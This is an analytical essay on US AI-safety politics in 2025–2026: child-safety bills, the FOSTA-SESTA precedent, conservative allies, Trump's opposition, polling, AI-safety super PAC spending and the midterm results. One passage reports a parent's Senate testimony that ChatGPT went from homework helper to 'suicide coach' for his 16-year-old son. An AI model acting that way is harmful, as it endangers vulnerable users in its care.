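Recommendations are less secure than searches. An official could argue that a stream of videos about gender had contributed to a teenager's anxiety, and claim to object to the design, not the opinion. The company might win in court, but it could avoid the case by no longer recommending such videos to anyone under 17. Teenagers could still search for them, but that is most useful to those who already know what to look for. No official would have censored anything, so there would be no decision to challenge. In a 2022 letter to Congress, quoted in Washington Blade's *Sen. Blumenthal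 defends Kids Online Safety Act* (2023), a coalition of organisations warned that companies would face "substantial pressure to over-moderate".

Early critics feared enforcement by conservative state attorneys general, so in February 2024 the sponsors left enforcement of the duty of care to the FTC. The change was meant to reassure LGBTQ groups and was sensible at the time, but in July 2025, under Trump, the FTC took up one of the causes those groups feared when it held a workshop on the "dangers" of gender-affirming care for minors. The House version, which Blackburn thinks is too weak, would give state attorneys general a role again. But it omits anxiety, depression and compulsive use, the harms that would be easiest to interpret too broadly, so it is safer in that respect.

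Hawley's bill poses a different risk because it would exclude all minors, regardless of what the enforcer thought of them. A gay teenager with nobody to confide in would lose the chatbot too. EFF, a digital-rights group, objects that the bill doesn't let parents consent or users appeal a mistaken age estimate. ITIF adds that some companions can tutor or coach minors. These benefits are real for some users, but letting companies decide which emotional relationships are good for children would give up most of what Hawley wants.

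Florida's bill poses the most direct risk because it would let parents obtain transcripts of their child's chatbot conversations. A boy who told a chatbot that he was gay before he told his parents could lose his privacy as soon as they asked for the transcripts, even if every official applied the law fairly. KOSA's safeguards, by contrast, explicitly do not require companies to disclose a minor's messages or search history. Florida could remove parents' access to transcripts and keep the warnings about self-harm.

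### The case for the bills

Parents who have lost children give the bills their moral force. At a Senate hearing that Hawley chaired in September 2025, Matthew Raine testified that ChatGPT had begun as a homework helper and ended as a "suicide coach" for his son Adam, who died by suicide at 16. Megan Garcia, who later spoke at the Future of Life Institute's assembly, testified about her son the same day. Bereaved parents stood with Hawley when he introduced his bill the next month, according to his office's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025). Others joined Blackburn at a rally for KOSA in May 2026.

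Raine's testimony also bears on how widely Hawley's bill should apply. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill barring children from AI chatbots* reports civil-liberties groups' complaint that the bill's definitions could keep children from using chatbots for homework or customer service. The customer-service complaint is weak because Hawley's substitute text exempts chatbots that can only answer on a narrow subject. The homework complaint is harder to dismiss, because a general chatbot that responds warmly to a student's troubles might count as a companion. But Adam Raine was using a general chatbot, so a law that covered only products sold as friends or lovers might have missed his case, the one parents cite most often.

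KOSA's supporters can also show that they listened to its critics. Richard Blumenthal, the bill's Democratic sponsor, told the Washington Blade in 2023 that he "would never put my name on any bill that targets" LGBTQ people. He said the sponsors had narrowed the duty of care in consultation with LGBTQ groups, and that this had changed those groups' positions. That round of changes also added the right to search. After the redraft of February 2024, several groups, including GLAAD, the Human Rights Campaign and the Trevor Project, which works to prevent suicide among LGBTQ young people, said they would no longer oppose the bill. The clause on viewpoints was added in 2025.

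Those groups only dropped their opposition, and they judged a text that Joe Biden's FTC would have enforced. Still, they had good reason to look for hidden risks, and their decision counts against Techdirt's claim that KOSA "is designed to silence" transgender people. LGBTQ teenagers may also gain from the bill. Laura Marquez-Garrett, a lawyer who works on social media cases, said these teenagers often go online for affirmation and find material that leaves them depressed or suicidal.

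### The precedent of FOSTA-SESTA

Critics of child-safety laws often cite FOSTA-SESTA, a 2018 federal law against online sex trafficking. Spitfire News cites it as a warning in its report on Humans First. The law's main target was Backpage, a classified-advertising site on which traffickers had sold children. Several victims' lawsuits had failed because of Section 230, the liability shield that Blackburn's AI plan would end. FOSTA-SESTA removed that shield for some trafficking claims. It also made running a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution a crime punishable by up to 10 years in prison, or 25 in aggravated cases. The Senate passed the law 97 to 2.

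The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in June 2021 that the Justice Department had brought only one case under the new crime in almost three years. Prosecutors could bring older charges, such as money laundering, and had used existing law to seize Backpage five days before Trump signed FOSTA. The auditors also found that the market had scattered and many sites had moved abroad, which made it harder for investigators to gather evidence.

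Companies reacted much faster than prosecutors. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements in March 2018, before the law took effect, because it did not want to risk the rest of its business. Sex workers lost places where they found clients and sometimes checked whether those clients were dangerous. Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf studied the effects in *Erased* (2020), written with the sex workers' group Hacking//Hustling. Of 98 sex workers who answered their online survey, about 72 per cent reported greater economic instability, and about a third reported more violence from clients.

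The survey cannot show how much of the harm FOSTA caused. It relied on volunteers recruited through sex workers' networks and had no comparison group, and sex workers lost Backpage at almost the same time as FOSTA became law. But its results are consistent with what Craigslist did, and the auditors' finding shows that the law could have effects without many prosecutions.

Companies might respond to KOSA in the same way they did to FOSTA. Platforms could quietly withdraw recommendations about gender or sexuality, and a low number of enforcement actions would not prove the law harmless. But the response would probably be smaller. FOSTA threatened website owners with prison over material close to what Congress meant to suppress, while KOSA creates a civil duty about design, protects searches and bars enforcement by viewpoint. LGBTQ users are also a large, lawful audience that platforms want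 to keep, so a company has much less reason to remove them than Craigslist had to close a section that earned it little.

Hawley's bill is closer to the precedent. It combines criminal fines with an unclear definition of a companion chatbot, so a company unsure whether its general chatbot qualified could protect itself by excluding all minors. Teenagers who use such chatbots safely would lose the most. Congress could reduce this harm with a clearer definition, which would also help companies determine how to treat products like the one Adam Raine used.

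## Whether the conservative allies are dependable and have changed outcomes

AI safety groups accept the drawbacks of working with populist conservatives because they expect votes and political pressure in return. Some people inside AI safety doubt that this support will last. The LessWrong user dr_s argued in September 2025 that populist conservatives are loyal to Donald Trump and have no settled view of technology, so much of their opposition to AI would disappear if Trump told them AI was good. Dr_s also thought many speakers at the National Conservatism conference were annoyed mainly because chatbots did not share their politics. A company could win those speakers over with a conservative chatbot that was no safer than any other.

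Geoffrey Miller, who had spoken at the conference, asked how many Trump supporters dr_s had talked to about AI. Dr_s was relying on press quotations and the movement's behavior on other issues. Trump has since opposed these conservatives several times, which provides better evidence than either of them had.

### When Trump took the other side

The Republicans who resisted the ban on state AI laws in 2025 went against Trump, who supported it. Only about four Republican senators, including Josh Hawley, were firm opponents, fewer than the final vote of 99 to 1 suggests.

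The allies faced a harder test in September 2026. On September 12 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind said they supported a coordinated slowdown, and more than 1,000 AI researchers had recently endorsed one, according to a Wall Street Journal report by Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar (2026), *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*. Trump replied the next day that people were "bringing up things that won't happen", and on September 14 he called the fears a hoax. David Sacks and others said that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just left Anthropic with a public warning, had coordinated with nonprofits that Republicans consider hostile to the industry. Coxon said he had acted on his own. A Republican who spoke up for AI safety that week contradicted the president and risked being seen as his enemy.

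Steve Bannon did it anyway on the 15th, at the Future of Life Institute's assembly. The press saw this as a break with Trump, as in WHRO's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026). Solender reported that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their evaluation bill the same day. In early October, Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026) relayed a Politico report that Hawley's "populist push" was still exposing a split in the party.

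Some Republicans in Congress joined Trump in rejecting guardrails, according to Boudreaux (2026), in *Trump bashes AI regulations as rift in Congress widens*. Conservative columnists also defended him. Doescher (2026), in *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough*, accused Democrats of marching "in lockstep" behind the heads of the AI laboratories, and Ossowski (2026), in *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race*, praised Trump for resisting a slowdown. These columns gave Republican readers a reason to see the slowdown as a Democratic cause, but they are not evidence that anyone changed sides.

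Bannon and Hawley kept to their stated positions, but neither had to cast a vote. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, had called agreement on federal rules that year "almost unimaginable". CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress passed AI safeguards. A delay might have forced Republicans to choose between Trump and Hawley's bill, but the bill never came to a vote.

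Florida came closer to a real test of whether conservative allies are dependable. Its Republican-led Senate twice passed Governor Ron DeSantis's AI bill against the Trump administration's wishes. DeSantis and nearly every senator kept supporting the bill, but it died because the Republican speaker of the state House, Daniel Perez, never brought it to a vote. Perez may have had reasons of his own. The number of conservative allies may therefore matter less than whether they hold the posts that can stop or advance a bill.

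Bannon and Humans First also present their opposition as helpful to Trump. In December 2025 Bannon said that catering to the technology companies "is a trap for Trump", according to AlterNet's *Bannon warns Trump is walking into trap*, which summarises an Axios article. The Axios writers expected most Republicans to go along with the president and called his views on AI "de facto GOP orthodoxy". Chris Barron of Humans First told Axios that his group had "been loyal supporters of the president from the very beginning" and trusted him to see what his base wanted.

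This lets a Republican criticise Trump's policy without leaving his movement, but it limits how far the criticism can go. Humans First had requested mandatory approval, and Trump's June order ruled it out, yet Amy Kremer called the order a win. She had not changed her mind about AI, but a group puts little pressure on the president when it treats his refusal as a victory.

Voters defied Trump more openly over data centres. On 1 September, TechRadar's *SuperPACs are funneling millions of dollars into pro-AI candidates* reported his warning that communities which rejected them would end up "backwards and poor". Two months later, voters decided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio, according to Gage. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Ballots do not record a voter's party, so nobody can say exactly how many Republicans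 ignored him. People were also voting about electricity, water and land near their homes, so the results do not show what they would accept on superintelligence.

Dr_s's second prediction, about conservative chatbots, has been less accurate so far. Dr_s had described Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, as an early attempt to avoid "woke" AI. Grok did not satisfy the leading critics. Hawley introduced his evaluation bill that same month, Joe Allen was still debating against AI a year later, and Bannon counts Musk among the technology billionaires he wants to restrain. A more conservative chatbot might satisfy people who mainly want an audit for anti-conservative bias, but it would not address objections to job losses or to the power of the company that built it.

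### What Republican voters think

Two national polls from September 2026 show how Republicans viewed AI soon after Trump dismissed its dangers. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, the two days after the "hoax" remarks, with a margin of error of four points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of 2.9 points, by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The table also includes the Future of Life Institute's February poll.

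| Poll | Answer | Republicans | Democrats | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | Prefer human control and corporate accountability to fast progress with few rules | 73% (Trump voters) | 89% (Harris voters) | 80% |
| *Trump and AI* | Put safety before innovation in AI | 73% | 80% | 76% |
| Labow | AI is developing too quickly | 54% | 76% | 64% |
| *Trump and AI* | Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 40% | 4% | 19% |
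| *Trump and AI* | Approve of how Trump is doing his job | 77% | 4% | 37% |

Republicans were much happier with Trump (77 per cent) than with his AI policy (40 per cent). The gap is far too large to be a sampling error, even though the margin of error for Republicans alone is wider than four points. If Republicans simply adopted the president's positions, the two figures should be close.

However, only 18 per cent of Republicans disapproved of Trump's AI policy, while 42 per cent were not sure. Most of those who did not approve were therefore undecided, and some might well support the policy if he made AI a test of loyalty. When asked what Trump himself prioritises, 42 per cent of Republicans said innovation, 28 per cent said safety, and 30 per cent did not know. Voters who want safety and believe that Trump wants it too can support both him and safety without seeing a conflict. Safety groups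 could try to correct that belief, but they would have to criticise Trump in front of his own supporters.

The wording of the questions also matters. "Safety" is easy to choose over "innovation" when the question doesn't mention a drawback, and the parties differ by only seven points on that question. They differ by 22 points on whether AI is moving too quickly, perhaps because agreeing implies that the present government has let it happen. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September survey in which half of voters said "too fast", compared with 64 per cent of adults in the AP-NORC poll.

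The AP-NORC results give the coalition's main demand some support. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. Labow found similar shares in both parties. Republicans and Democrats also gave similar priority to protecting workers and promoting innovation, but they differed more on the environment and on competition with other countries. Appeals to human control therefore divide voters less than arguments about competition with China, which is Trump's main reason for rejecting a slowdown.

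The February poll allows a rough estimate of Republican opinion on superintelligence. Sixty-nine per cent of respondents favoured prohibiting it on the Statement's conditions, and 9 per cent disagreed. If half of the respondents had voted for Trump, at least 38 per cent of his voters must have favoured the prohibition, even if all the other respondents did, and at most 18 per cent can have opposed it. Support among his voters was probably higher, since some of the other respondents were surely undecided. The institute wants a prohibition and asked about a conditional one, which is easier to accept. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that a different survey in October found that more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

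Polls like these can't show what Republicans would think if Trump campaigned hard against AI rules, but a randomised experiment could. Researchers would ask Republicans whether the government should have to approve powerful models before release, after telling a random half of them that Trump opposes this. Suppose 70 per cent of those told nothing about Trump agree. If only 40 per cent of the others agree, dr_s is right about ordinary voters, but if 65 per cent do, Trump's opinion matters much less than dr_s feared. The difference would be smaller today than in 2025, because more people already know Trump's position.

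### The Public First network

AI safety donors tested their appeal to both parties in the midterm elections. The largest part of their effort was Public First, a group made up of a nonprofit and three super PACs. The nonprofit, Public First Action, may campaign on issues and does not have to name its donors. It funds Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats; Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans; and a bipartisan committee also called Public First. Brad Carson runs the Democratic committee and Chris Stewart runs the Republican one, according to the election tracker of the newsletter Citation Needed.

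The separate committees let the network give each party's voters a different message, and they also make its money harder to trace. Super PACs must name their donors, but Defending Our Values can truthfully list Public First Action without naming that group's own donors. The PAC had raised $8.41 million by the end of September, about 94 per cent of it from Public First Action, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). The largest gift from an individual was $100,000 from Jan Leike, who works at Anthropic.

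Anthropic is the best-known source of the money. By late June, Public First Action said it had raised $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). After the election, Gage put Anthropic's contribution at $40 million. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million directly to the bipartisan super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

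Anthropic said that Public First Action could not use the first $20 million to "influence federal elections", according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. The gift could still increase election spending if it pays for staff and research that other donors would otherwise have funded, because Public First Action can then spend those donors' money on elections. In June, Anthropic was the only publicly named donor, so the public could not tell who had supplied roughly three-quarters of the $80 million.

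This arrangement gives critics from AI ethics another reason for distrust, because a company that sells AI is paying to elect the people who will regulate it. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) lists Anthropic with OpenAI, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz in a small group of donors that together gave more than $180 million. Citation Needed mentions that critics have suggested the policies Anthropic supports would benefit its business. Anthropic wants stronger rules than Andreessen does, but a candidate who wins with its help may find it awkward to vote for a rule the company dislikes.

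According to a tally Citation Needed made during the campaign, the network had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans and $7.2 million supporting Democrats. It had spent another $8 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans.

### What the midterms showed

The network's Democrats did well in November. Gage lists Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener in San Francisco among the winners. Four of its Republicans lost: Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas, Rhett Marques in Alabama, and Scott Singer in Florida. Singer, who was backed by AI safety donors, lost to the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, who had support from the tech right's network, Leading the Future.

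Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska, was the exception. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Defending Our Values had spent roughly $250,000 on him before his primary. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) shows that a Democratic advertisement attacked him for supporting tax breaks for Meta, so his victory was not a victory for hostility to technology companies. He is also not among the four Republican senators Crawford thought most likely to cross party lines on technology.

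AI safety advocates spent heavily on one Democrat who lost. In June, Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's law on advanced AI, in a primary for a House seat, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. That was nearly twice the $7.88 million that Defending Our Values had spent on all its candidates by 1 December. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety and wanted rules for AI.

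The two main counts of AI election spending give similar totals. Transformer's tracker, which Gage uses, shows $72.3 million by 6 November, with AI safety and left-wing populist committees well ahead of the tech right. Stan cites $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, from a separate tracker run by the writer Molly White. Outside groups spent $3.69 billion on all House and Senate races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026), so AI money was only about 2 per cent of the total.

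The Democratic wave makes it hard to tell whether this money changed anything. Republicans lost that year regardless of who backed them. Only 3 per cent of the $345.1 million spent by SLF PAC, the main super PAC for Senate Republicans, went to the winning side, compared with 100 per cent of the spending by WinSenate, its Democratic counterpart, according to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026). Public First's success with Democrats and failure with Republicans resembles other groups' results, and would probably have looked the same if its advertisements had had no effect.

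To measure the network's effect, researchers would have to compare each Republican it backed with similar Republicans in similar districts. If a candidate with the network's support lost by four points, and comparable candidates without it lost by six, the money may have gained him two points. The comparison would still be difficult, because committees choose candidates they expect to do well and other groups spend money in the same races. Wiener would probably have won his safely Democratic city without help.

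The advertisements are another reason for caution. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's Democratic arm told voters in Utah that its candidate had "fought back against MAGA", while another AI super PAC advertisement called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". A voter who responded to either message was choosing a side on Trump, so the result is not evidence of what that voter wants done with AI.

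The same uncertainty applies to the industry's defeats. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline". She lost, but so did most Republicans in close races. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that cryptocurrency and AI committees together had backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races called.

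Anger about AI may have helped Democrats. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the technology companies, counted 136 federal and governors' races in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements on technology, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with some Democratic victories. If the anger did help Democrats, it probably also hurt some Republicans who wanted AI rules themselves. Susan Collins, who had helped lead the effort to remove the state-law ban, lost her seat in Maine.

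Supporting AI safety was not enough to save a Republican in a bad year, though the elections do not show that conservative voters reject candidates who favour it. The defeat makes the issue less attractive to ambitious Republicans, unless they conclude that Trump's position contributed to the loss.

### Conservative allies after January 2027

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and will need only four Republican senators to bring an ordinary bill to a vote. Democratic representative Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that her party cannot wait until 2028 to deliver guardrails. Hashim expects a federal law in early 2027 requiring the most powerful models to be tested and approved, and thinks Democrats now have much less need to compromise. Safety groups can therefore be heard in Congress without Bannon's help.

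However, the Democratic majority is less secure than it looks. Moderates won in states such as Kansas and progressives won elsewhere, and in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect the party to divide over AI. If three Democratic senators opposed a bill, its supporters would need seven Republicans instead of four. Crawford's four most likely candidates, who include Hawley, were not on the ballot in 2026 and will all remain in the Senate. But two of the Republicans who mattered most in the fight over state laws will be gone, because Collins lost and Blackburn is leaving to become governor.

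Conservative allies matter most once a bill reaches the president. Overriding a veto would take eleven Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. Raw Story reported that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told MS NOW in September that they took the risks of AI seriously. Even if all of them kept their seats and voted for an override, the override would probably fail. Safety groups would have to find many more Republicans or persuade Trump to sign the bill.

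Hashim thinks Trump might sign, because he hates losing and may blame the advisers who shaped his AI policy. Loyal conservatives could be more useful than Democrats in persuading him. Bannon warned in 2025 that Trump would lose his strongest supporters if he sided with the technology companies, and Bannon can now point to a heavy defeat, even though AI did not decide it. Trump is more likely to listen to that argument from Bannon than from Bernie Sanders, but he has shown little sign of listening to either, and in September he ruled out the executive action that Bannon wanted.

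Trump's successor may be no easier to persuade. Irwin and colleagues report that the directors of Innovation Council Action, a pro-AI group, include executives from Sacks's venture capital firm and a consultant who apparently oversees JD Vance's relations with donors. If Vance becomes the Republican nominee in 2028, populist conservatives will have to decide whether to oppose their own candidate on AI.

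Republican state governments will remain important even if Congress acts. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state AI laws to survive the election, although a federal standard has become more likely. Texas and Georgia elected Democratic governors, but safety groups still need Republican votes to pass a law in states where Republicans control the legislature. A single Republican speaker can easily stop such a law, as happened with the Florida bill.
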